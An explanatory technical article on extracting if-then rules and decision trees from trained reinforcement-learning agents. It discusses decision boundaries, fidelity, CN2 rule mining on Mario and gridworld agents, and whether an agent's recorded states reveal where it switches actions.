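# Extracting rules from reinforcement-learning agents: sampling typical states or decision boundaries

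## Agents, decision boundaries and rule extraction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The agent is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about which action the agent will take in a given state. Rule extraction tries to describe the agent's behavior in a form people can understand. An investigator collects many states, together with the action that the trained agent chooses in each, and fits a short list of if-then rules or a decision tree that chooses the same actions.

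The extracted rules depend heavily on which states they are fitted to. Researchers usually let the agent run and record the states it visits. Coppens and colleagues fed an agent's recorded behaviour to a rule-mining algorithm. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) objected to this work in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, arguing that in complex environments an agent "may not necessarily act near its decision boundaries". The recorded states may then lie far from the places where the agent switches from one action to another, and rules fitted to them do not show the conditions for the switch. Samadi and colleagues instead fitted rules to counterfactual states, which are versions of a state changed just enough that the agent chooses a different action.

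### States, actions and values

Samadi and colleagues used the example of a car on a multi-lane highway. Their simulated car has five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or keep the lane while speeding up, slowing down or holding speed. The reward at each step is the car's speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for a collision. The agent sees the road as the last four bird's-eye images, which are no use for writing readable rules, so the rules use time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles hit each other if both keep their present speeds. A car 40 metres ahead, with the distance shrinking by 8 metres a second, has a time to collision of 5 seconds.

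This translation into readable quantities loses information. For example, the time to collision is 5 seconds both when the agent approaches a car 100 metres ahead at 20 metres a second and when it approaches a car 10 metres ahead at 2 metres a second. The network may well act differently in the two scenes, but a rule based only on times to collision would have to treat them the same.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Some networks instead output a probability for each action, and always taking the most probable action makes the policy deterministic.

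The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The choice of γ matters a good deal for a car, because a crash ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as a crash now at γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much at γ = 0.99.

The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, write it as the immediate reward plus the discounted action value at the next state s′, averaged over the states that might come next:

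Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

Here π is the policy, and π(s′) is the action it chooses in s′. A value-based agent estimates Q for each action and takes the action with the highest value. Other training methods adjust the policy directly and may never produce a Q, so a definition of where the agent changes its action should not rely on Q.

### Where the policy changes its action

Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, defines decision boundaries using only the policy. The action region of a is the set of states in which the policy chooses action a. Since a deterministic policy chooses exactly one action in each state, the regions do not overlap, and together they cover the state space. The decision boundary between a and a′ is the set of points that belong to the closures of both regions, where a region's closure is the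 region together with its edge. If the state is a single number, the boundary consists of switching points; with two numbers it is usually a curve, and with more it is usually a surface. Pokou presents these definitions for optimal policies, but they apply equally to suboptimal ones.

A region can consist of several disconnected pieces, and there is no guarantee that a neural network will produce only a few. Pokou uses the average number of pieces per action as a "fragmentation index". In a state space of separate points, such as the squares of a board, the closures of different regions never touch, so the boundary has to be described in terms of neighbouring states with different actions.

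For a value-based agent, the boundary between actions a and a′ can also be described as the states s where Q(s, a) = Q(s, a′) and no other action has a higher value. This holds if the values vary continuously with the state and cross at the tie. If they only touch, the agent prefers the same action on both sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state is just the time to collision with the car ahead, t, between 0 and 10 seconds, and that Q(t, stay) = 2t and Q(t, left) = 8. The agent changes to the left lane when t is below 4 and stays in its lane when t is above 4, so the boundary is at t = 4. If the agent can also brake, with a constant value of 9, it brakes at t = 4, and the tie there between staying and changing lane has no effect on its behaviour. The only boundary is then between braking and staying, at t = 4.5.

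The action gap is the difference in value between the best and the second-best action in a state. With only the two actions, stay and left, the gap is 10 at t = 9, 0.2 at t = 4.1 and zero at the boundary. Bellemare and colleagues show why small gaps matter with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Eating brings a reward of 1 and a one-in-two chance of moving permanently to a bad state, while abstaining brings neither. They set the value of the bad state so that abstaining is better by a small amount ε. An error of size ε in the estimated values is then enough to make the agent eat the cake.

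Such a mistake need not lose much reward. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a small action gap makes confusing the two actions more likely but reduces the resulting loss. But the gap measures the loss from departing from the best action only once, as *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out. In Bellemare and colleagues' example, an agent that eats the cake every time loses ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε at γ = 0.9.

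The action gap and the distance to the boundary are different quantities, although they rise and fall together in the lane example. The gap is a difference in reward, while the distance is a change in the state, measured here in seconds. A state very close to a boundary can have a large gap if the network's values change steeply, and a state far from any boundary can have a small gap if the values are nearly flat. A "boundary state" therefore means a state close to the boundary under some stated measure of distance.

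### From a trained agent to a set of rules

Policy distillation is the training of a second model to reproduce the actions or action scores of a trained policy. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Policy Distillation* for agents that play Atari games. They trained a student network much smaller than the original, the teacher network. The term covers a family of procedures, and Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that subtle variations between them can change the objective that the student optimises.

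If the student is a model that people can read, it is a surrogate for the policy. This is one of two main routes to an explainable agent, according to *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026); the other is to build the agent out of a readable model from the start. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Minimal Experience to Achieve Efficient Interpretable Policy Distillation*, break the surrogate route down into three steps:

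1. Train an agent until it performs well.
2. Collect pairs of a state and the action that the agent chooses in it.
3. Fit a readable model, such as rules or a decision tree, to the pairs.

In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) used decision trees to approximate an agent for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The agent was a network with 38,531 parameters. They ran it for 750 episodes and kept 148,452 state-action pairs, chosen so that both actions appeared equally often. The smallest decision tree to earn the maximum average reward had 6 parameters. This means it had three tests, since each test needs one parameter for the quantity being tested and one for the threshold.

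A decision tree sends each state down a single path. Each node on the path compares one quantity with a threshold to choose the left or right branch, and the leaf at the end holds an action. The tests along the path, joined by "and", form an if-then rule. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use the path to explain why the agent acted as it did in a particular state. Under a rule that Samadi and colleagues extracted from one of their highway agents, the agent changes to the right lane if the time to collision is below 7.34 seconds on the left, 5.96 seconds ahead and 9.64 seconds on the right.

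Figures like 5.96 look like facts about the agent. To see what they depend on, one has to know how the tree picks its thresholds. Suppose the data for the lane example consist of six states. At times to collision of 1, 2 and 3 seconds the agent changed lane, and at 9, 9.5 and 10 seconds it stayed. The learner sorts the states and considers a threshold between each pair of neighbours, usually the midpoint. It scores every candidate by how mixed the actions are on either side. A common score is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the actions: 0.5 for a group that is half and half, and 0 for a group with only one action. The six states together score 0.5. A split at 2.5 leaves two lane changes below the threshold and a mixture of one and three above it, for a weighted average of 0.25. A split at 6, halfway between 3 and 9, leaves both sides pure and scores 0,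 so the tree takes it:

IF time to collision ≤ 6 THEN change lane, ELSE stay.

The agent actually switched at 4 seconds. The six states are consistent with that threshold, and the procedure chose 6 only because it takes the midpoint between the two neighbouring states. If those states had been at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds, the same procedure would have put the threshold at 4.0.

When there are several quantities, the learner tries every threshold for each, picks the best, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Each test uses a single quantity, so the edges of the regions run parallel to the axes. If the agent changes lane whenever the car ahead is nearer in time than the car on its left, the true boundary is diagonal, and the tree can only approximate it with a staircase. More steps improve the fit but lengthen the list of rules. Dahlin and colleagues also tested "soft"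 trees, whose nodes combine all the quantities. These can follow a diagonal, but their tests are harder to put into words.

### Fidelity, and what the rules are for

Fidelity is the standard measure of how well a surrogate matches the policy. *ReShap* (2026) computes it in the usual way, as the share of states in a set S on which the two choose the same action. The general definition replaces the set with a probability distribution μ over states:

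fidelity under μ = 1 − μ({s : surrogate(s) ≠ policy(s)})

It is the probability that they agree on a state drawn from μ, whether or not the agent was right.

The same tree and agent can have very different fidelity under different choices of μ, so the number is meaningless unless μ is stated. The tree above, with its threshold at 6, disagrees with the policy between 4 and 6 seconds. If μ is uniform over 0 to 10 seconds, fidelity is 80%. If μ is the agent's ordinary driving, and only one moment in 200 falls between 4 and 6 seconds, fidelity is 99.5%. Boundary fidelity, which counts only states within a second of the true boundary, is 50%.

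Published agreement figures differ in which states they were measured on. Dahlin and colleagues used a regular grid of states where they could, and held-out recordings where the states were images. For a simulated racing car on three tracks, their deepest tree agreed with the network on over 99% of the held-out frames, but those frames came from the same twelve episodes as the training data. For CartPole, the grid covers cart positions out to ±2.4, although every episode begins within ±0.05 of the centre, and Dahlin and colleagues suspect that many grid states seldom occur in actual runs. The grid also limits both velocities to ±0.05, although they can take any value, so it probably leaves out many states that do occur.

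The right μ depends on what the rules are for, and people extract rules for two rather different reasons. One is to replace the agent. A small tree takes less compute to run than a network and is easier to check. If it earns the same reward, it hardly matters that it disagrees with the network in states that never come up or where both actions are about equally good. The three-test CartPole tree succeeds by this standard, but we may still learn little from it about where the network with 38,531 parameters changes its action.

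The other reason is to state the conditions under which the agent changes its action. For instance, Samadi and colleagues found that one of their highway agents changed lanes only when the time to collision with the car ahead was extremely small, and they suggested training it with a γ closer to 1 so that it would look further ahead. An engineer who wants to make that kind of correction needs an accurate threshold, and a tree whose threshold is two seconds off would mislead her even if it earned full reward.

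Extraction methods do not always keep these aims apart. Liu and colleagues name both as advantages of the same procedure, since the surrogate can be used to verify what the agent has learned and can also replace the agent. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats them as competing objectives, with a coefficient that shifts the weight from reward towards agreement with the original policy. Even when all the weight is on agreement, someone has to decide on which states the two should agree. An investigator who wants to know when the car changes lanes can use the states that the agent visits on its own, or choose states that it may never visit and query it for its action there.

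## Mining rules from an agent's recorded behaviour

In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) extracted rules from an agent that plays a level of a Mario computer game, relying on the states that the agent visits on its own. This is the method that Samadi and colleagues criticised for missing decision boundaries. In the mining phase, Coppens and colleagues recorded the trained agent and fitted a short list of rules to the recording. In the refinement phase, they ran the agent again, looked for states where it and the rules chose different actions, and split up the rules at fault.

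The agent gains reward from red coins and loses it from green and blue ones. At each step it chooses one of six actions, pressing one of five buttons or none. Its input is a 10-by-10 grid centred on Mario, in which each square has one of 24 values, standing for an empty square or a particular kind of block, coin or enemy. The network receives the grid as 2,400 zeros and ones, but a program can turn these back into named objects without losing information. The rules can therefore refer directly to the network's input, which was impossible for the highway agent with its bird's-eye images.

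### Labelling the recorded states

Coppens and colleagues trained the agent with Bootstrapped Dual Policy Iteration, which produces a policy that gives each action a probability. They chose this algorithm because the probability estimates how likely the action is to be the best one. Two actions with nearly the same probability should therefore be about equally good, while clearly worse actions have probabilities near zero. The researchers ran the trained agent for 50 episodes and recorded the state and all the action probabilities at every step.

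The obvious next step would be to label each state with its most probable action. Instead, they gave each state a set of actions:

L(s) = {a : π(s, a) ≥ τ · max π(s, a′)}

Here π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s, and the maximum is over all actions a′. The number τ, between 0 and 1 and set to 0.9 here, controls how close an action's probability must be to the highest. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for jumping, 0.37 for moving right and 0.23 for pressing nothing. The cut-off is then 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, so the label is the set {jump, right}. A rule that chooses either action counts as correct, and the rule learner can pick whichever makes the list shorter.

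### How CN2 builds and scores rules

The rule learner is a modified form of CN2, an algorithm from Clark and Niblett's *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (1989). CN2 builds its list one rule at a time:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and so covers every state.
2. Extend it by one condition in every possible way, score the results and keep the best few.
3. Extend each of these in the same way, and continue until no acceptable extension remains.
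4. Add the best rule found so far to the list, remove the states it covers, and start again with the rest.

The list ends with a default rule, which has no conditions and gives the most common action. The action for a state comes from the first rule in the list whose conditions hold. Clark and Niblett acknowledge that this ordering makes individual rules harder to understand, because each rule applies only where none of the earlier ones do.

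The original CN2 scored rules by entropy, a measure of how mixed the actions are among the states that a rule covers. Coppens and colleagues used weighted relative accuracy, which also rewards a rule for covering many states. Call a state positive if the agent's action there is the one in the rule, and negative otherwise. If a rule covers p positive and n negative states, out of P and N in the training set, its score is

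WRA = (p + n)/(P + N) × (p/(p + n) − P/(P + N))

A rule's score is the share of states it covers multiplied by its gain in accuracy over choosing the same action everywhere. In an invented recording of 1,000 states, the agent jumps 700 times and moves right 300 times. A rule for jumping that covers 500 states and is wrong in 50 of them scores 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1. A rule for moving right that covers 20 states and is never wrong scores 0.02 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.014. The jumping rule is less accurate but scores about seven times as high.

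The formula needs a change when states can have several labels. A state labelled {jump, right} can count as both positive and negative, so p + n may be larger than the number of states the rule covers. Coppens and colleagues replaced the two sums with the numbers of distinct states, e for those the rule covers and E for the whole training set:

WRA for sets = e/E × (p/e − P/E)

A state with several labels now counts as positive if the rule's action is one of them, and as negative otherwise. In a 2020 workshop version of the paper, Coppens and colleagues compared the ordinary and modified scores on artificial data with two labels, where some points had both. The ordinary score led to seven rules and the modified one to three.

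Short lists can be less accurate, however. *Predictive Performance of Weighted Relative Accuracy* (Todorovski, Flach and Lavrač, 2000) compared this score with plain accuracy in CN2 on 23 datasets. Switching to this score shrank the average ordered list from 33 rules to fewer than 5, but raised the average error from 15.1% to 20.1%. Accuracy fell most on rare classes, because a rule for a common class can cover many more examples. On a dataset with 19 classes, most of them rare, the error rose from 9% to 49%.

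Janssen and Fürnkranz, in *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics*, likewise found that weighted relative accuracy produces rules that are too general. The score amounts to the share of all positive examples that a rule covers minus the share of all negative examples that it covers, with equal weight on each. When they varied the weights on 27 datasets, predictions were most accurate with almost twice as much weight on the negative share. Rules learned from an agent's policy with this score therefore tend to miss small regions where the agent does something unusual.

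### A grid with mud in the middle

Coppens and colleagues first tried the method on a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent has to walk to the top right corner. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering one of a few muddy cells near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good.

It is easy to see how much the sets help if we leave the mud aside. Of the 399 cells other than the goal, 361 have two best actions. In the 19 cells along the top the agent has to go right, and in the 19 cells along the right edge it has to go up. Number the columns X from 0 to 19. The rule "IF X ≤ 18 THEN right" covers 380 cells and is correct in all of them. If each cell instead has a single label, picked at random from its best actions, the same rule appears to be wrong in nearly half the cells. Standard CN2 with random labels accordingly divided the grid into several sectors, while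 the modified version found only two rules:

- 1: IF X ≤ 18 THEN right
- 2: IF X = 19 THEN up

An agent that follows them walks to the right edge and then up to the goal. This is a good summary of the policy, but it omits the detour around the mud. The refinement phase added the detour by replacing rule 1 with six rules, as Coppens and colleagues list them, where Y is the row:

- 1.1: IF X ≤ 18 AND Y = 10 AND X ≥ 8 AND X ≤ 9 THEN up
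- 1.2: IF X ≤ 18 AND X ≥ 10 THEN right
- 1.3: IF X ≤ 18 AND X ≤ 8 THEN right
- 1.4: IF X ≤ 18 AND Y = 11 THEN up
- 1.5: IF X ≤ 18 AND Y = 9 THEN down
- 1.6: IF X ≤ 18 THEN right

The list changes the agent's action in only four cells. The agent now goes up at (8, 10), (9, 10) and (9, 11), and down at (9, 9). The rules are tried in order, and rules 1.2 and 1.3 cover every column except X = 9, so the last three rules apply only in that column.

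Four cells are about 1% of the 380 that rule 1 covers, so getting them wrong barely lowers the rule's score. The four cells are consistent with a cross of five muddy cells centred on (10, 10). If the mud is laid out that way, an agent that followed the original two rules along row 10 would walk through three muddy cells and receive a penalty of 10 for each.

On the same layout, the refined behaviour is slightly short of optimal, although Coppens and colleagues describe it as optimal. From (8, 9), the rules move the agent right to (9, 9) and then down to (9, 8), which takes two more steps than going up at (8, 9) and passing above the mud. The rules lack one further exception, and high fidelity over the whole grid would not reveal the omission.

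### Ten rules for Mario

For the Mario agent, Coppens and colleagues tried several sets of conditions and printed the most readable result. Its rules refer only to squares in the upper right quarter of the grid, in front of Mario, and they state what a square contains, not what it lacks. Each rule has at most five conditions and must cover at least 20 recorded states. As with the times to collision on the highway, these rules leave out some of what the network sees.

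The mining phase produced ten rules. Under rule 2, for example, Mario moves right if a particular square contains a brick and there is a red coin in front of him. Seven rules make Mario jump and three make him move right, while the other four actions never appear. Rule 9 has no effect because the default rule after it also makes him jump.

These rules produced poor returns. Jumping is most often the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the rules make him jump too much. The scoring formula's bias towards common classes probably contributed. The sets of labels do not seem to have been the main cause, because Coppens and colleagues also mined rules with τ = 1, which keeps only the most probable action, and got a longer list that performed about as badly.

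They concluded that requiring higher accuracy from the rule learner would not solve the problem. A wrong action may ruin the run in one state and make no noticeable difference in another, but the accuracy score counts both mistakes equally.

### Splitting the faulty rules

The refinement phase uses a new run of the original agent:

1. Run the agent for an episode. In every state, compare its action with the action that the rules would choose, and note which rule applied.
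2. If the actions differ, add the state and the agent's action to a separate training set for that rule.
3. Balance each of these sets with recorded states that the rule classified correctly.
4. Run CN2 on each set, starting from the faulty rule, so that every new rule keeps the old conditions and adds others.
5. Put the new rules in front of the old one in the list.

If the list still performs badly, the investigator can refine it again. In the Mario experiment, one round was enough. Rule 4 originally made Mario jump whenever two particular squares were empty. One of its refinements keeps these two conditions, adds five more, and makes Mario move right instead. Four of the five new conditions specify what a square does not contain. Coppens and colleagues had excluded such conditions from the first list to keep it readable, but allowed them during refinement.

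They then ran the refined rules and the original agent for 50 episodes each. They judged the two equivalent, and the box plots of the returns overlap heavily. For comparison, a bad agent scores about 100 on this level, and the plot's scale goes up to 1,000.

This is good evidence that the refined rules can replace the agent on that level, but it does not show that ten rules can. According to the workshop version, refinement adds many rules, but neither version gives the final number. Coppens and colleagues regard the result as a hierarchy, in which a reader starts with the ten general rules and looks up the exceptions as needed. That seems a sensible way to present a long list, but a reader who stops at the general version of rule 4 will believe the agent jumps in some states where it moves right.

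The experiment also leaves open how well the rules describe the agent's choices. Coppens and colleagues compared only returns, with no figure for fidelity.

### Near-equal actions blur the boundary

Samadi and colleagues objected to where the recorded states lie, but the labels matter too. If the action probabilities vary continuously with the state, two actions are equally probable at the boundary between them, and both still pass the 90% cut-off close to it. With only two actions, a state keeps both labels until the more probable action has a probability above 52.6%. A rule's threshold can fall anywhere in this band of states with both labels without causing an error on the training data.

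The width of the band depends on how one applies the cut-off. For value-based agents, Coppens and colleagues suggest applying it either directly to the action values or to probabilities computed from them with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the action value. In the earlier lane example, staying was worth 2t and changing lane was worth 8, where t is the time to collision, so the agent switched at 4 seconds. With a softmax, states between about 3.95 and 4.05 seconds get both labels. With the cut-off on the action values, the band is eight times as wide, running from 3.6 to 4.44 seconds.

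Applying the cut-off directly also fails when values are negative, as they usually are in a task like the muddy grid, where every step carries a penalty. If the best action has a value of −10, the cut-off is −9, and no action passes.

The blurring does little harm if the rules are meant to replace the agent, but it is a problem for an engineer who wants to know where the car changes lane. More recorded states near 4 seconds would not help her, because the learner would treat both actions as correct in all of them. She would have to set τ to 1 and accept a longer list.

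### Refinement depends on where the agent goes

The refinement phase partly answers the objection about boundaries, because it collects extra data where the rules have put a boundary in the wrong place. The lane-changing tree from the previous section had its threshold at 6 seconds, while the agent switched at 4. The tree and the agent disagree only between these two values, so every state that refinement adds helps narrow down the true threshold.

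How quickly this works depends on how often the agent visits those states. If one step in 200 falls between 4 and 6 seconds, a run of 1,000 steps yields about five disagreements. Under the Mario settings, a rule must cover at least 20 states, so a new rule for this region alone would need about 4,000 steps of driving. Its threshold would also depend on which states were recorded. Coppens and colleagues built their learner on the CN2 code in Orange, an open-source data-mining library, and that code takes numerical thresholds only from values that occur in the data.

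If the agent never comes within 6 seconds of another car, the investigator finds no disagreements, and the threshold stays at 6 however many episodes are run. The agent is also in control throughout the refinement run, so the comparison leaves out states that only the rules would lead to. For example, a driver following slightly wrong rules may get much closer to the car ahead than the agent ever does. Collecting states while following the extracted rules would cover such cases, but the Mario experiment used the rules for control only in the final 50 episodes, after refinement was complete.

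## Why recorded states can leave the boundary undetermined

Samadi and colleagues put their objection in one sentence, in a comment on the rule mining of Coppens and colleagues. In complex environments, they wrote, the agent may not act near its decision boundaries; "hence, the rules do not indicate the boundary conditions". The sentence gives a premise and a conclusion, but leaves out the steps between them. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

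1. A competent agent visits only a small part of the state space.
2. The visited states may all lie well inside the agent's action regions.
3. Many different boundaries then fit the recording equally well.
4. The rule learner chooses among these boundaries by its own habits, such as placing thresholds at midpoints.

If the visited states lie well inside the regions, they leave the boundary undetermined, as an example will show. Whether they lie there depends on how agents behave, and Samadi and colleagues give no measurements of this.

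### A lane change at 3 seconds

Suppose an agent changes lane whenever the time to collision with the car ahead is below 3 seconds, and otherwise stays in its lane. Traffic is light, so the time to collision is nearly always above 8 seconds. Now and then another car cuts in just ahead, and the time to collision drops at once to less than 2 seconds. The recorded states therefore lie either below 2 seconds or above 8, and a decision tree puts its threshold halfway between:

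IF time to collision ≤ 5 THEN change lane, ELSE stay.

This rule agrees with every recorded state, but it is wrong between 3 and 5 seconds. Any threshold between 2 and 8 seconds would fit the recorded states equally well. Ten thousand more states from the same kind of traffic would not narrow that range.

Even the threshold of 5 seconds depends on how the investigator records the data, although the agent stays the same. She could just as reasonably record 1 divided by the time to collision, which rises as a crash gets closer. The states on either side of the gap are then at 0.5 and 0.125, their midpoint is 0.3125, and the threshold is 3.2 seconds. If she uses logarithms, the threshold is 4 seconds. A learner that takes thresholds only from recorded values, like the one Coppens and colleagues used, would choose a threshold close to 2 or 8 seconds.

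The learner may also pick the wrong quantity. Suppose other cars cut in only when the agent is driving slower than 20 metres a second, and the agent drives faster than that the rest of the time. The rule "IF speed ≤ 20 THEN change lane" then fits the recording perfectly, although the agent's actions don't depend on its speed. This test and a test on the right quantity both separate the actions completely, so the tree may pick whichever it tries first.

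An engineer who used the 5-second threshold to judge how cautious the agent is would believe that it leaves its lane when the time to collision falls to 5 seconds, but it actually waits until 3. The rule would also mislead anyone who used it to predict the agent's behaviour in denser traffic, where a time to collision of 4 seconds might be common.

The mistake would not harm someone who replaces the agent with the tree in the same light traffic. The tree takes the same action as the agent in the first state, so it faces the same possible next states, where it again takes the same action, and so on. As long as the time to collision never falls between 3 and 5 seconds, the tree earns the same return on average. The usual checks therefore cannot expose the mistake. Fidelity on a new recording would be 100%, and a comparison of returns would show no difference.

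### How much of the state space agents visit

Liu and colleagues plotted how often trained agents visit each state in two small environments, using recordings of 500, 3,000 and 5,000 states. In Predator-Prey, the agent chases a randomly moving prey on a 20-by-20 map. The state is the horizontal and vertical difference between their positions. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it loses 1 point per step until it catches the prey. Most of the recorded states cluster around (0, 0), where the two are close together.

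In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the recorded states accumulate in a G-shaped area. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in almost every environment they know, but they plot the states only for these two.

One proposed explanation is action preference. Two actions may lead to the same final reward, but the network's estimated values for them usually differ slightly, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. It therefore keeps repeating much the same behaviour, and a longer recording mostly adds more of the same states.

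This probably explains some of the narrowness, but recorded states in Predator-Prey pile up near (0, 0) for a simpler reason, which is that every successful chase has to end there, whichever route the agent takes. Only 4 states are one step away from (0, 0), while 40 are ten steps away. If each chase passes through every distance about once, a state next to the prey gets ten times as many visits on average as a state ten steps from it. States would pile up there even if the agent chose at random between equally good moves.

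*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) provides better evidence that agents visit few states. Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents to control simulated walking robots, and let each agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, agents trained with the common algorithm PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but in 81.6% of tests where they took over from other PPO agents. Lan and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the states that six Humanoid agents visited, and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm.

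The states of different agents were just as separate for Ant, a four-legged robot that is much easier to balance. Yet when one PPO agent took over from another, it failed only 3.5% of the time. So an agent can visit a narrow set of states and still cope well outside it. These robots also have continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, so there are no boundaries between separate actions. The experiment supports the claim that agents visit few states, but it can't be used to test whether those states are far from a boundary.

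Some newer rule miners use generated states as well as recorded ones. *ORCAID* (2026), designed for continuous actions, groups the visited states into clusters and creates new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres. Whether this would help with a missing boundary depends on the amount of noise. If the lane-changing agent's clusters were centred at 1 and 12 seconds, noise of half a second would produce no states near 3 seconds.

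### Agents that stay close to their boundaries

An agent can visit very few states and still be near its decision boundary all the time. A thermostat that heats the room below 20 degrees and stops above 20 will keep the temperature close to 20, so nearly every state it visits is near the boundary. The same happens in CartPole, because the agent has to keep switching between pushing left and right to balance the pole.

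An agent with a deterministic policy changes its action only when its state crosses a boundary. If the state changes in small steps, the recording will then contain a state close to the boundary on each side. For example, when a car approaches the one ahead at a steady speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. An agent that chooses an action once a second will therefore record several states as that time falls from 8 seconds to 2. This is why the lane-change example needed other cars to cut in.

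The point may even apply to the highway agent that Samadi and colleagues found changing lanes only at the last moment. If the agent often drove right up to slower cars, an ordinary recording would show quite well where it switched. The recording would show less about how that decision depended on the cars on either side, whose times to collision also appear in the extracted rules.

Mountain Car provides direct evidence that an agent visits states close to its decision boundaries. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020) plots position against velocity for 10,000 states recorded in 92 successful runs. The agent can push in either direction or do nothing, and these three actions are "quite mixed" in the lower part of the plot. Many of the states there must be close to states in which the agent acts differently.

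Dhebar and colleagues replaced this complicated pattern with rules built from two short formulas. The rules disagreed with the agent in about 8.1% of the states but still got the car to its goal in 99.8% of episodes. Here the recorded states contained plenty of detail about the boundary, and the rules omitted some of it for simplicity.

The pile of states in Predator-Prey may also be on a boundary, although Liu and colleagues assume that piled-up states are mostly interior ones, which add little knowledge of the boundaries. The agent should move right when the prey is directly to the right and up when it is directly above, so the four action regions plausibly meet at (0, 0). That would put the pile where the boundaries are closest together. This is an inference from the rules of the game, as Liu and colleagues did not measure distances to the boundary.

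If it is correct, the recording covers the centre of the boundary in detail but very little of the rest. When the prey is ten squares right and ten squares up, moving right and moving up are about equally good, so small differences in the network's estimated values determine where the agent switches between them. The recording has few states there to locate the switch.

Suppose an agent on the 20-by-20 grid from the previous section follows the two rules that Coppens and colleagues first mined, going right until it reaches the last column and then up to the goal. Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, counts a grid state as a boundary state if the policy chooses a different action in at least one of the neighbouring states above, below, left or right. By this definition, 38 of the 399 cells other than the goal, or about 10%, are boundary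 states. An agent that starts in the bottom left corner makes 38 moves, and 20 of them, more than half, begin in a boundary state.

Yet the recording doesn't show what the agent does in the other 361 cells. It would be the same if the agent went up in all of them. A tree would happen to get them right, because a single test on the column separates the recorded actions. A recording can therefore miss part of the boundary even when the agent is close to it much of the time.

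The first ten Mario rules went wrong in states that the agent visits on its own, so their poor returns are not evidence for the objection.

### Policy churn and near-ties

An agent may also be close to a boundary in the sense that two actions have almost the same estimated value. Some evidence suggests this is common. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single training update changes an agent's preferred action in states from its stored experience. In tests of two kinds of value-based agent on 15 Atari games, the preferred action changed in about 9% of states for one kind and 6% for the other.

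This is far more change than practitioners expected. When Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 of them how many updates it would take for the preferred action to change in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. The preferred action was still changing in about 5% of states per update after the agents had stopped improving.

Two further results link these changes to near-ties. Advantage Learning, a training method that widens the action gap by lowering the estimated values of the other actions, made the preferred action change much less often. Schaul and colleagues also studied Catch, a toy game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. While the ball is still high, the next move often makes no difference, so the action gap under the best possible policy is then zero. Late in training, most changes happened in states like these, and few happened where the next move was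 critical.

But the share of states where the agent's preference changes does not measure the share of near-ties. Schaul and colleagues think the main cause of the changes is noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) also describes how training on a small batch of states changes the network's outputs for other states. A large enough change in those outputs could reverse a preference that was not close to a tie. When Schaul and colleagues replaced most of the learning network with a linear model, preferences changed far less often.

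The agent's continuing changes during training are a reason not to read too much into the exact threshold in an extracted rule. Two copies of an agent, taken one update apart, may earn the same reward and still choose different actions in one state out of twenty. Once training stops, the agent has a definite boundary that an investigator can describe, but in states where the actions are nearly tied, another update might have moved it.

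### Near by which measure?

So far, "near" has referred to time in seconds, distance in grid squares or difference in estimated value. These measures can give different results for the same recording, so the objection can be right under one and wrong under another.

For an agent that sees images, the most direct measure is the difference between pixels. The highway agents see four images containing 32,768 pixels in all. Samadi and colleagues point out that searching for a small change to an image that alters a network's output tends to produce noise that people cannot see. By this measure, almost any driving scene may be close to a boundary, in which case the objection would fail for a trivial reason. Knowing that the car brakes when a few hundred pixels become slightly darker would not help an engineer.

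Samadi and colleagues therefore measured distance in 24 meaningful quantities, including the vehicles' positions and velocities, when they generated counterfactual states. A scene is then close to a boundary if moving a car a few metres would change the agent's action. This makes much more sense for driving, but the result depends on the units. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so moving a car by 10 metres counts as much as changing its speed by 10 metres a second, unless the investigator rescales the quantities.

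Converting the scene to times to collision changes the distances between scenes again. Moving the car ahead 10 metres nearer reduces the time to collision by half a second if the agent is closing on it at 20 metres a second, but by 5 seconds if it is closing at 2 metres a second. Scenes with the same times to collision are at distance zero from each other, even if the agent acts differently in them.

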